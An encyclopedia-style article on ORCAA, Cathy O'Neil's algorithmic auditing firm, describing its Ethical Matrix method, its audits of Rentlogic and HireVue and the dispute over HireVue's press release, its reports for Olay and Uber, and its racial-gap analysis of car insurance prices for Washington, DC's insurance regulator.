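# ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's algorithmic auditing firm

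## How ORCAA began, how it audits, and its first public audit

O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA, is a small American consultancy that examines algorithms for ways they could harm people. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded it in 2016, the year she published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a bestselling book about the damage scoring systems do in schools, courts and workplaces. ORCAA's clients have included a hiring-software company, insurance regulators, state attorneys general and a start-up that graded apartment buildings.

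ORCAA audits an algorithm in one particular use, to find out whom it could harm and whether it does. The same code needs another audit if it is used for something else. In *Auditing as policy* (2023), a note for the OECD's competition committee, O'Neil gives the example of a risk score for type 2 diabetes, which a doctor can use to keep a patient well and an employer can use as a pretext for not hiring someone. Demand for such audits grew slowly. As late as 2021, companies had no obligation to hire an auditor and no standard defined what an audit should contain, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021).

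### From a hedge fund to an auditing firm

O'Neil earned a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard and became a professor at Barnard College. In 2007, just before the credit crisis, she left for the hedge fund D.E. Shaw, and later moved to the risk firm RiskMetrics, as Amstat News' *Cathy O'Neil* (2023) recounts. In Super Data Science's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), she said she found that hardly anyone in finance cared about risk, because the big banks were getting bailouts. She quit, became a data scientist in online advertising in 2011 and joined the Occupy Wall Street movement. Her Occupy colleagues taught her to think about power and about who usually suffers from bias, and she began asking the same questions about data science.

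That led to the book. O'Neil calls a predictive algorithm a "weapon of math destruction" if it has three properties, which she named in a talk covered in DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* as opacity, scale and damage: people cannot see how it works, it makes decisions about a great many of them, and it hurts some of them unfairly. One of her examples is the model New York City's education department used to rate teachers on the growth in their pupils' test scores. Teachers with low scores risked losing their jobs. After a journalist obtained and published the teachers' scores, a high school mathematics teacher found that the same teacher could score very differently from one class to the next. O'Neil could not check the model herself because its licence did not allow even the department to see the code.

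The definition does not require technical sophistication. O'Neil told Super Data Science that some of the scores judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested are just questionnaires with a points total, and she ranks them among the most frightening systems. They worry her because nobody in particular is accountable for their mistakes and the people they score cannot opt out.

A court case gave O'Neil the idea for the business. While writing the book, she worked for the Illinois Attorney General on a case against a payday lender that forced borrowers to buy a sham insurance product. She used the lender's data to reconstruct how the company operated and calculated that the insurance pushed the effective annual interest rate above 500%. She put the state's legal limit at about 36%. Her graph persuaded the judge that the company had to repay its customers. Nobody continued the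 measurement after the case, because no rule required other lenders to calculate the rate. O'Neil thought that lenders should publish such a figure every quarter, and that employers should publish similar figures for bias in their hiring algorithms.

Cathy O'Neil announced ORCAA on her blog, mathbabe, on July 22, 2016, in a post titled *Auditing Algorithms*. In later interviews she has dated the start to October of that year. At the time of the post she had a web page and a legal filing but no clients, and she asked readers for a logo. She planned to work as a consultant first and, if all went well, to become a more formal auditing firm "with open methodologies and toolkits". In the same post she described a limit of the Oaxaca decomposition, a statistical technique that splits a gap between two groups into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to the different weight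 those characteristics carry. She wrote that it could be used to locate a problem but not to decide what to do about it, and that she had noticed the same limit in many of the tests she was studying.

### Who pays, and for what

O'Neil had expected her book to make companies worry that their hiring algorithms might break anti-discrimination law, but few did. In May 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that ORCAA had six clients. Press attention that month brought "a bunch of inquiries", O'Neil wrote in mathbabe's *ORCAA featured in MIT Technology Review* (2018). She told The Markup that the most common reason she did not get a job was legal. Lawyers told her that if she found a problem their company could not fix, the company would lose its "plausible deniability", because it could no longer say that it had not known.

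ORCAA now sells several things besides audits. ORCAA lists on its website:

- audits of a single use of an algorithm, which end in a report with recommendations;
- statistical bias testing on a platform called Pilot, including the annual tests that New York City requires of hiring tools;
- advice on governance, such as internal policies and checks on software vendors;
- the design of "cockpits", meaning sets of measurements that a client watches while its system runs;
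- workshops and training for audit and risk teams.

ORCAA has a core staff of three. O'Neil is chief executive, the lawyer Thomas Adams is chief operating officer and general counsel, and Jacob Appel designs tests and conducts audits. Nine outside affiliates add expertise that the firm is too small to keep on its payroll. They include the data journalist Meredith Broussard, the AI auditing researcher Deborah Raji, two Princeton sociologists, and O'Neil's mother, Betty, a database specialist.

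O'Neil founded ORCAA to help companies check their own algorithms, and its website shows the logos of clients including Siemens, Consumer Reports, the Illinois Attorney General and the city of Amsterdam. Private companies usually came to the firm because they feared regulators or lawsuits. O'Neil told Super Data Science in July 2026 that these clients had disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election. Federal agencies had also stopped working with ORCAA, so its remaining work was for law firms, often on class actions, and for state attorneys general. O'Neil has also set up a non-profit, OCEAN, which offers the same data analysis to lawyers whose clients can't afford ORCAA's fees.

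### The Ethical Matrix

Every ORCAA audit starts by asking for whom the system could fail. The auditors organise the answers in a grid called the Ethical Matrix. It comes from the bioethicist Ben Mepham, who put ethical principles on one axis and the affected parties on the other. His principles were wellbeing, autonomy and justice, and the parties included producers, consumers, animals and the natural environment, as *A Proposal for a UK Ethics Council for Animal Policy* explains. One early use was in the debate over a hormone that makes cows give more milk. ORCAA keeps the affected parties but replaces the principles with specific concerns about the system being audited.

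The auditors first define the use case, meaning who uses the algorithm, on whom, where, and to decide what. This identifies the stakeholders, who include every group the algorithm's use affects, even people who neither built nor bought it. The auditors then ask each group how the system could fail or succeed from its point of view. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, her 2023 statement to a US Senate forum on AI, O'Neil explains that they talk to stakeholders directly because the usual measures of success, such as accuracy or profit, tend to be the priorities of whoever deploys the system. Other stakeholders, such as job applicants, may have different priorities.

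The groups form the rows of the grid and their concerns form the columns. The auditors then colour each cell by severity. In O'Neil's talks, red marks a likely major problem, possibly a civil rights violation, green marks a good outcome, and amber is in between. The grid below is a much simplified illustration for a tool that scores job applications. Its entries are invented and do not come from an ORCAA audit.

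| Stakeholder | Tool rejects good candidates | Tool favours one group | Nobody can explain a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who apply | Amber | Red: past hires were mostly men | Amber |
| Applicants with disabilities | Red: a timed test may hide ability | Red: no data on outcomes | Red: no way to ask for an adjustment |
| Employer | Amber: loses talent | Amber: risks a lawsuit | Green |
| Software vendor | Amber: may lose the client | Amber: may lose the client | Green: protects its method |

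The slides in *Algorithm Audits* (2025) describe the last step, which turns the worst cells into statistical tests and lists of repairs because colours alone are not conclusive. The red cell for women, for example, could be tested with the impact ratio, a common measure that divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the tool passes 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women to an interview, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

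That figure is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests a discriminatory effect. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, ORCAA's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out in a note that this is a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, not a law. If the tool had passed 35 women instead of 36, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. That is a good reason not to treat the threshold as conclusive when the numbers are small. The ratio also cannot show why the rates differ. For that, ORCAA has a separate procedure, Explainable Fairness, which accounts for legitimate factors such as experience and then measures the gap again.

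An auditor has to choose carefully what to measure. In *Auditing as policy*, O'Neil imagines a tool that gives each candidate a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, from which managers pick people to interview. An auditor worried about bias against women could compare average scores, the share of each sex in each tier, or the share of each sex that gets an interview. These measures can give different results, because two groups can have the same average score while one fills most of the top tier, and managers' choices can undo or worsen a disparity the tool produced. O'Neil would consider tracking all three, as separate dials in the client's cockpit. Each dial needs a "redline", a threshold at which someone has to act.

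The approach suits a tool with a single purpose. O'Neil concedes in the same note that nobody can audit ChatGPT or the Facebook newsfeed comprehensively, because the possible pairs of stakeholder and harm are endless. She advises picking the most serious pairs, such as teenagers and eating disorders, and addressing them one at a time.

### Where judgement enters

ORCAA says that no universal checklist could replace discussion, so the results depend on who is invited to take part. If nobody speaks to applicants with disabilities, the grid may have no row for them, and no later test will look for harm to them. O'Neil wants a review board with broad stakeholder representation to draw up the list, and she said in the DataIQ talk that the grid has to serve people who "don't have a seat at the table". But the auditor and the client decide whom to call, and a grid they filled in from imagination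 would look just like one based on interviews. ORCAA's own article in MIT Sloan Management Review includes a matrix filled in from imagination and labels it a sketch for that reason.

Someone then has to colour the cells, and O'Neil uses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, to show how much depends on that choice. The news organisation ProPublica studied about 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. O'Neil drew a matrix for ProPublica's argument, with the cell for that error in red. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that it defined fairness differently. One of its criteria was predictive parity, which means roughly that a high score is correct equally often for both groups. O'Neil drew a second matrix for this reply. The two matrices could differ even if both sides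 accepted the data, because the sides disagreed about which error mattered.

The method does not resolve such a disagreement. *An Ethical Framework for the Use of Horses in Competitive Sport*, a paper that considers Mepham's matrix for a different purpose, lists among the matrix's weaknesses that it offers no way to weigh one stakeholder's interests against another's. The matrix also has room for only a limited number of stakeholders. ORCAA's version also lacks a way to weigh interests, and O'Neil answers that the choice exists anyway. A county that uses an algorithm to screen calls to a child abuse hotline has to accept some mix of children left in danger and children taken from safe homes. She does not claim to know the right ratio, but she wants the county to set one openly and monitor it instead of leaving it to a programmer's default.

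This is a fair defence of the matrix as a way to organise an argument, but the matrix is a weaker basis for certifying an algorithm unless outsiders can see who took part, which cells were red, and what the tests found.

### Rentlogic

ORCAA's first public audit involved a certificate of that kind. Rentlogic was a New York start-up that gave the city's rental buildings letter grades from A to F, like the hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Yale Fox founded it in 2013 after finding mould in a new apartment. The landlord had refused to deal with it, and only a call to the city's 311 line brought an inspector and a fine.

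The grades came from public records, chiefly those of the city's buildings and housing departments. In *Rentlogic's Data-Powered Ratings for NYC Rentals*, Fox told Crowe (2020) that New Yorkers filed more than 4,000 complaints a week, but Rentlogic counted only city-confirmed violations from the previous five years. The formula ranked each building against all the others in the city and gave landlords credit for fixing problems promptly. Rent and amenities did not affect the grade, according to Quartz's *New signage alerts New York City renters*. Most buildings earned an A or a B.

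Landlords still objected. Brick Underground's *A startup that rates apartment buildings drew the ire of landlords* (2018) reported that one of them, Arik Lifshitz, blamed the only F among seven similar buildings on a single resident who "used to call the city on us day and night". Fox replied that complaints did not count, only violations issued by inspectors. That answers the charge that one tenant can ruin a building's grade just by complaining. But inspectors often come because a tenant has called, as Fox had, so a building whose tenants are afraid to call may get a better grade than it deserves. An auditor would want to test for that.

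ORCAA audited the algorithm, and Rentlogic could then display a mark that O'Neil had devised. The mark is a seal for algorithms that are "accurate, unbiased, and fair", according to *This logo is like an “organic” sticker for algorithms*, an article that ORCAA's website reproduces and credits to Wired. ORCAA's audits covered everything from the software's programmers to its training data and output, MIT Technology Review wrote at the time. O'Neil was to repeat the Rentlogic audit once a year, according to The Real Deal's *Rentlogic adds advisory board to weigh in on landlord ratings*. A yearly check made sense because the rating kept changing. By 2018 Rentlogic was testing a scheme that let owners contest a grade by hiring an outside inspector, and it later added extra credit for "good landlord practices".

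Rentlogic made its money by certifying buildings. Landlords paid a monthly fee, averaging about 20 cents per apartment, to display a good grade, which Fox said would let them charge higher rents. The city's records limited how far Rentlogic could inflate a customer's grade, but the company had a commercial reason to make good grades easier to get, and inspections and extra credit were ways to do so. O'Neil had seen this danger before the financial crisis, when top credit ratings propped up bad mortgage securities, and she told Super Data Science that part of her aim with ORCAA was to do better than that.

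Tenants were less well represented. Of the 18 people on the board that advised Rentlogic on how harshly to grade, The Real Deal identified one as a tenant organiser, Cea Weaver. Lifshitz also had a seat. Weaver wanted better ways to measure evictions and the loss of rent-regulated apartments. Fox said Rentlogic had tried counting lost rent-regulated apartments but dropped the idea because public data were not clear enough. A landlord could therefore renovate a building, permanently remove its apartments from rent regulation and still hold an A, a problem tenants would probably have coloured red in ORCAA's matrix.

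The public descriptions of the mark do not show how ORCAA dealt with any of this, so renters who saw the mark had to trust ORCAA's judgment. The article on ORCAA's website gives no error rates, no comparison of grades between neighbourhoods and no threshold for counting an algorithm as fair. Fox told Crowe that Rentlogic was taking "a proactive approach to issues surrounding machine bias", but did not mention any findings or changes that resulted from the audit.

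In an email interview in early 2020, AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil acknowledged that her clients tended to have good and thoughtful algorithms, while the makers of the destructive ones "would never hire me to audit them". She had no easy answer to the conflict of interest that arises when the client pays. She had tried to sell audits to large companies that use hiring algorithms, arguing that they would be liable if something went wrong, but the companies did not believe that they would be. When the interviewer asked where to find the "public-facing documentation" that ORCAA advertised on its website, O'Neil replied that ORCAA had done only one such report, for Rentlogic, and that the contract did not require Rentlogic to make it available. The field was so new, she wrote, that ORCAA had "very little leverage on such matters".

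## The HireVue audit and the dispute over what it showed

In 2020 ORCAA audited a larger client, HireVue, a Utah company that sells software for video interviews. HireVue released the report, so outsiders could compare ORCAA's findings with what HireVue announced. The differences started an argument about whether companies were using audits as advertising.

Job candidates using HireVue answer a fixed set of questions on a webcam, with no interviewer present, and some also play short games. The employer's staff can watch the recordings, or HireVue's software can score them. More than 700 companies used HireVue, including Delta, Hilton and Unilever, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, said that only about 20% of customers used the automated scoring (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I.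 algorithm audit*).

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit group, filed a complaint about that scoring, *In re HireVue*, with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. HireVue had said that it did not use facial recognition, a term that often means identifying a person from their face. But the commission also applies the term to software that predicts emotions from faces, and by HireVue's own account facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. EPIC therefore called the denial deceptive. It also called the scoring unfair, partly because candidates could not see their scores, learn how the algorithm had produced them or meaningfully challenge them.

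### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA conducted the audit in April and May 2020. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, an eight-page document dated December 15, 2020, covers only pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, including students recruited on campus. The software scored each candidate on communication, team orientation, problem solving, willingness to learn, adaptability, dependability, drive for results and initiative, and cognitive ability. The employer ranked candidates by these eight scores. Those at the top went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at everyone in between.

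The audit did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue built around outcomes an employer cared about, such as sales or how long employees stayed. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, having found that clients learned more from complex examples.

The auditors interviewed data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff at HireVue. They also spoke to one of HireVue's customers, an AI fairness researcher, a group representing neuro-atypical candidates (Integrate Advisors) and two representing minority candidates (Jopwell and re:work). Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that ORCAA had interviewed job candidates too, but ORCAA lists no candidates, only organisations that represent them. The auditors and HireVue then used an Ethical Matrix to identify possible "dealbreakers". ORCAA did not publish the matrix, so readers cannot see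 how the auditors rated each concern for each group.

### HireVue's rule for releasing a model

ORCAA's first finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Much of the support for this came from checks HireVue already ran on its own models.

HireVue compared pass rates by gender, age, race and ethnicity, and applied two tests. The first used the impact ratio, calculated from those rates. HireVue cleared the model if the ratio was above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, and the sample had at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It treated a ratio below 0.8 as inconclusive if the sample was small, or if the shortfall was slight and other measures of the gap were reassuring, and otherwise as evidence of adverse impact. The second, a z-test, checked whether chance could plausibly explain the gap, at a significance level of 5%.

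HireVue withheld a model only if it failed both tests. Suppose 102 of 340 white candidates pass and 12 of 60 black candidates do. The pass rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67, which is well below the first test's threshold. But with only 60 people in the smaller group, the z-score is about 1.6, below the 1.96 needed to fail the second test, so HireVue could still release the model. It would advise the employer not to reject anyone based on the assessment, and would monitor the model, adjust it or gather more data. ORCAA did not report how often this happened or whether employers took the advice.

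Both tests applied to the cutoff between rejection and going forward. In the use that ORCAA audited, the top candidates also went straight to an interview, and a given gap in scores between groups has a larger effect on the ratio of their pass rates at that higher cutoff. Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist who wrote a separate audit for HireVue (2020), noted that HireVue had calculated ratios for its interview algorithms with a pass mark at the 34th percentile. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart, a mark that 70% of the higher-scoring group pass is passed by about 59% of the other group, for a ratio of 0.84. If the mark is raised until only 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, about 5.7% of the other group do, and the ratio falls to 0.57. HireVue did measure whether a model ranked one group above another,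 but ORCAA describes this as a way to choose between models that showed no adverse impact.

HireVue also looked for proxies, variables that could stand in for race, gender or age. It removed a variable that was highly correlated with one of these only if the variable also predicted the outcome poorly. Disability and religion got less attention because employers often do not collect data on them.

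### Short answers, accents and people who gave up

The audit did uncover a problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they had too little content, for instance when the candidate was inaudible. The audit prompted an analysis, which showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. The main reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers for accurate scoring, then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in set-aside rates.

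The resulting scores may still be unfair. HireVue had begun setting videos aside because some groups might be disadvantaged if an algorithm scored answers with little content, but after the fix, the algorithm again scored many of those answers. If it gives "I don't know" a low score, minority candidates will lose points more often than others, without a person watching the video. HireVue could have checked this by having people score the same short answers and comparing the results by ethnicity, but ORCAA reported no such comparison.

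HireVue was working with a transcription company to learn how accents might influence the scores. It had compared native and non-native English speakers, though ORCAA did not give the result, and it had not yet looked at regional accents.

HireVue's records contained "suggestive evidence" that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, but could not show who had given up before starting. A test of pass rates can miss people who never finish. If half of one group quits and the rest pass at the same rate as everyone else, the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the group's overall pass rate has been halved. HireVue planned to survey job-seekers and to test messages encouraging people to finish.

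ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which of these remedies were complete and did not check them independently. This includes the company's claim that candidates now see a clearer explanation of the games.

### What the scores measure

ORCAA also checked whether the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests, and concluded that they did. This is a limited test of accuracy, since a model that matched human reviewers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. ORCAA did not test whether people with high scores went on to do the job well.

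Landers had examined that question for HireVue in October 2020. HireVue reported an average correlation of 0.47 between its scores and outcomes such as job performance and staff turnover, across 20 studies with 83,569 people. That would be a strong result for a hiring test, but Landers found that HireVue had not described the outcomes in enough depth. The human reviewers also agreed with one another somewhat less than he would have liked, though he said HireVue's figures might not be comparable with those in the research literature. He still judged HireVue's claims "generally justified". His evidence came from HireVue, through 18 hours of meetings and reading.

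Another requirement is that the same person should get similar scores on different occasions. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) treats this stability as necessary for validity and counts ORCAA's work among audits that focused mainly on bias. Landers, however, reported a mean correlation of 0.72 between the two scores of candidates who took a HireVue interview assessment twice, on average 37 days apart.

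A score may be stable and match the reviewers' ratings but still rest on a faulty assumption. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that audits of hiring tools usually check for bias between legally protected groups without examining the tool's underlying assumptions. If a vendor claims that its software can detect trustworthiness from a face, equal pass rates for men and women don't make the claim true. They want auditors to ask what a tool assumes about people and where the assumption came from, with help from social scientists and historians of science. In HireVue's case, that would have meant asking whether a few recorded answers can reveal something as general as adaptability. The question could have come up in ORCAA's interviews, but in its published findings ORCAA takes the eight competencies as given.

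### The press release and its critics

On January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release that presented the company as an industry leader in the ethical use of AI. Some of the release's wording was stronger than ORCAA's.

| HireVue's press release | ORCAA's report |
|---|---|
| "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | "The assessments work as advertised", in a report on pre-built assessments for early-career candidates |
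| ORCAA audited "a representative use case" | The case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" |
| No mention of custom assessments | "This audit did not cover custom assessments" |

The bracketed edit broadened the quotation, because "HireVue assessments" could mean everything the company sold. HireVue did say in the next sentence that ORCAA had looked at an assessment for early-career candidates, and it relied on that sentence when The Markup asked about the criticism. But by using the word "representative," HireVue encouraged readers to extend the result to the rest of its business, which ORCAA had warned against.

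Zuloaga defended the word, telling The Markup that the case had "substantial overlap with the assessments most HireVue candidates go through". An ORCAA audit applies to only one use, so its result would not carry over to other assessments just because they used the same models, though many may well have done so.

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, attacked the press release in Fast Company that month. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Engler, 2021), he wrote that HireVue had misrepresented a narrow audit and seemed "more interested in favorable press than legitimate introspection". He could not quote the passages that would have proved it, because HireVue required anyone downloading the report to agree not to share it in any way. He argued more broadly that a lenient algorithm auditor has little to lose, because the harm from a biased algorithm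 falls on individuals who may never learn of it, whereas a financial auditor suffers when a client with clean accounts goes bankrupt.

ORCAA's text supports Engler's main charge, but not his claim that the audit made clear that ORCAA had proposed "more holistic examinations" of HireVue's algorithms. The published report contains no such proposal.

Accounts also differ on who kept the audit narrow. *AI auditing* (2024), a study of the auditing industry, says that HireVue commissioned the audit and defined its scope, and treats this as a problem of independence. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. That fits ORCAA's usual method, and ORCAA's report confirms that the firm encouraged HireVue to choose a hard case. The concern about independence remains because HireVue was paying for the audit and had announced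 that it would continue working with ORCAA.

The Markup also reported that ORCAA had not examined the algorithms' code or training data. Zuloaga replied that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), she said that ORCAA had requested "multiple, specific analyses of the data and models" and had received all of them. Both accounts can be true if HireVue's staff ran the analyses and ORCAA read the results. Another hiring-software company, pymetrics, had allowed a closer inspection in 2020. Computer scientists led by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University spent three months checking its data, code and test results, and tried to make the system fail. They did not test whether the software picked good workers either.

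Parker denied to VentureBeat that HireVue had mischaracterised the audit and said he was proud of the outcome. O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment. Jacob Appel replied publicly for ORCAA, telling VentureBeat that any complaints about how HireVue had released the results should be seen in light of the lack of legal standards. He suggested that the law should require companies to disclose audit reports, as it requires listed companies to disclose their accounts. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, said in The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis" into marketing.

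### When facial analysis ended

The audit was not the reason HireVue dropped facial analysis, although HireVue announced the change in the same press release as the audit. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020, a month before ORCAA started work. HireVue stopped building the feature into new models then, but older models kept it until their annual review, so some candidates still faced it when HireVue made the announcement. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out was under way before the audit and noted two of the concerns behind it: the feature could make candidates uncomfortable, and it could flag people with head or face coverings for human review more often than others.

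Outside pressure probably contributed to HireVue's decision to drop visual analysis. Engler pointed out that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the AI fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, had resigned in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. EPIC (2021) presented the January announcement as a change that followed its complaint. In the press release, HireVue credited only its own research, which had found that better language analysis made visual analysis unnecessary. Speaking to VentureBeat, Parker also cited negative news coverage.

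Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data typically contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. In 2019, HireVue had said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score. These figures measure different things and may come from different models. If they applied to the same model, a candidate's face could have changed the score substantially while adding almost nothing to the model's predictive power. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still using intonation and behaviour after it stopped analysing faces.

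### Olay and Uber

Olay, Procter & Gamble's skincare brand, was more open about an unflattering result. In 2021 it hired ORCAA to examine Skin Advisor, an online tool that recommends products from a selfie. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, advised on the work. Olay's *03 Steps to #DecodeTheBias* reports that the tool was less accurate for the youngest and oldest users and "slightly less accurate for people with darker skin tones". Olay linked to the full report and said it had begun adding more varied faces to its data.

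Olay gave no error rates in that summary, so readers could not check what "slightly" meant. The audit was also part of an advertising campaign with national television spots, in which Buolamwini appeared, according to AdExchanger's *Olay Launches Campaign To Elevate Diverse Female Coders And Fight Algorithmic Bias*. Stephanie Headley, an Olay vice president, told AdExchanger that the company was "excited" by the findings because it had not known about the problem. An employer or its software supplier could hardly say that about a biased hiring test, which might bring a lawsuit and carries much more legal risk than a poor recommendation for a face cream.

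In December 2024 Uber published a report by ORCAA that assessed how the company organises responsibility for AI, rather than auditing one algorithm in one use. *Uber publishes ORCAA's report on its AI governance* (Appel, 2024) described the report's subject as Uber's "AI governance systems and processes" and congratulated the company on "its impressive work in this area". On its website Uber quotes a single sentence from ORCAA, which calls the governance structure "successful in achieving two critical things": defining AI risk broadly enough to include people outside the company, and making clear who is accountable for it. Uber also writes there that it uses AI to set prices and match riders with drivers, and that its data scientists test products for unintended disparate impact, but it does not give the results of those tests.

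## Measuring racial gaps in insurance for regulators

ORCAA has worked for at least two insurance regulators, in Washington, DC and Colorado. An insurance regulator can order every insurer in its market to hand over the same data. Companies such as HireVue, by contrast, could turn down an audit, and those that bought one controlled how the public heard about it.

In Washington, the client was the District's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB). It required every company selling private car insurance to submit customer records and applied the same tests to all of them, according to DISB's *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*. DISB wanted to measure the output of the insurers' pricing models, so it did not ask how the models worked. DISB said it would not publish any company's figures or use the results to decide whether a company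 could change its rates.

### The Explainable Fairness loop

ORCAA's procedure for this kind of work is Explainable Fairness. It starts from the idea that no group should do better than another on average unless a valid explanation accounts for the difference. ORCAA presented it in a set of slides, *Explainable Fairness* (2022), and it is the subject of a law review article by O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024), *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*. The steps are:

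1. Choose a protected class, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination, and an outcome, such as the price of a policy.
2. Measure the gap in that outcome between groups.
3. If the regulator thinks the gap is too large, the company proposes legitimate factors that might explain it.
4. Measure the gap again, accounting for the factors the regulator accepts.

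The loop ends when the regulator accepts the remaining gap or the company runs out of acceptable explanations. Which explanations are acceptable depends on what the algorithm is used for. In *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing*, Nibbelin (2026) reports O'Neil's view that a credit score might be a legitimate factor in lending but probably not in disability insurance, where age and type of injury have more to do with how long someone takes to recover.

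For car insurance, ORCAA's slides proposed the loss ratio as the outcome. This is the amount an insurer pays out in claims divided by the premiums it collects. A premium has to cover losses, expenses and profit, so:

loss ratio = 1 − (expenses / premium) − (profit / premium)

Two groups can therefore pay very different premiums and still have the same loss ratio, if their premiums are proportional to their claims. If the loss ratios differ, the cause must be a difference in expenses or profit. ORCAA thought insurers might be able to justify a difference in expenses, but probably not one in profit.

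The first regression in the slides is:

loss ratio = c + β₁ × Race + ε

Race is 1 for white, Asian and Pacific Islander customers and 0 for everyone else, c is a constant and ε is the variation left over. The gap is β₁. If it is very small or not statistically significant, the test is over. Otherwise the auditor adds the accepted factors, for example the value of the car and the customer's credit score:

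loss ratio = c + β₁ × Race + β₂ × Value + β₃ × Credit + ε

If β₁ is still large and significant, the disparity is unexplained.

### The balancing test

An insurer could make almost any gap disappear by controlling for enough factors that closely track race. To prevent this, *Explainable Fairness* applies a balancing test to most factors. The test divides how well a factor predicts the outcome by how strongly it acts as a proxy for race. It measures both by R², the share of variation that a regression explains. If credit scores explained 2% of the variation in loss ratios, and race explained 8% of the variation in credit scores, the result would be 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

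ORCAA wanted a minimum for this ratio, a maximum for each factor's proxy effect, and a maximum for how well all the accepted factors together could predict race. It called these limits x, y and z but did not propose values, so no one could yet use the test to accept or reject anything.

The loss ratio is also a poor choice for the numerator. Suppose an insurer already charges people with poor credit more in proportion to their expected claims. The loss ratio will then be about the same at every level of credit, so credit scores will hardly predict it and will fail the test because the insurer used them accurately. DISB later outlined a version that avoids this problem by measuring how well a factor predicts the number or size of claims.

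In a comment on the slides, Jacob Appel wrote that regulators would probably have to let insurers use the value of the car as a factor, even if it was highly correlated with race, because an insurer's fixed costs take up more of the premium on a cheap car. He suggested exempting factors with a clear causal link to expenses, but added that "we need to figure this out."

### Guessing race from a name and address

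Insurers do not record their customers' race, so ORCAA estimated it with Bayesian-improved first name surname geocoding (BIFSG), which uses census data on surnames and neighbourhoods, and a table of first names. Suppose a customer's surname is equally common among black and white people, so the odds that the customer is black are 1 to 1. If a black person is twice as likely as a white person to live on the customer's block, the odds rise to 2 to 1. If the customer's first name is also 1.5 times as common among black people, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a 75% probability.

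DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* explains that ORCAA calculated each customer's probability of belonging to each of seven census categories, then assigned the most likely one. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being black, this method labels all 100 black, although about 40 are not. Mistakes unrelated to premiums would make the gap look smaller than it is. But a black driver in a mostly white neighbourhood is more likely to be labelled white, and may also be wealthier and pay less than other black drivers. Such mistakes would exaggerate the gap. DISB did not estimate either effect.

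The data also had holes. ORCAA matched 303,260 of 322,329 addresses to a census block, or 94%, and relied on names for the rest.

### What drivers in Washington paid

DISB had already examined some insurers' pricing models and found nothing that would directly introduce bias. It could not tell whether factors such as credit scores, home ownership and marital status introduced bias indirectly, as proxies for race, so it collected data for 2019 to 2021. DISB (2024) published a draft report in May 2024, based on 23 insurers, and the final report followed in November.

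The main analysis covered policies for one driver and one vehicle, which made up 64% of the District's car policies. White drivers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849 and black drivers $1,031, which was $326 more than white drivers.

ORCAA then added possible explanations to a regression one after another. Driving record explained some of the gap, because black drivers had more at-fault accidents on record and insurers charge more for those. ORCAA also added the driver's age, sex and marital status, the age of the car, coverage limits, a previous lapse in insurance and a few other factors. All these factors together explained only about a sixth of the gap, leaving $271 unexplained.

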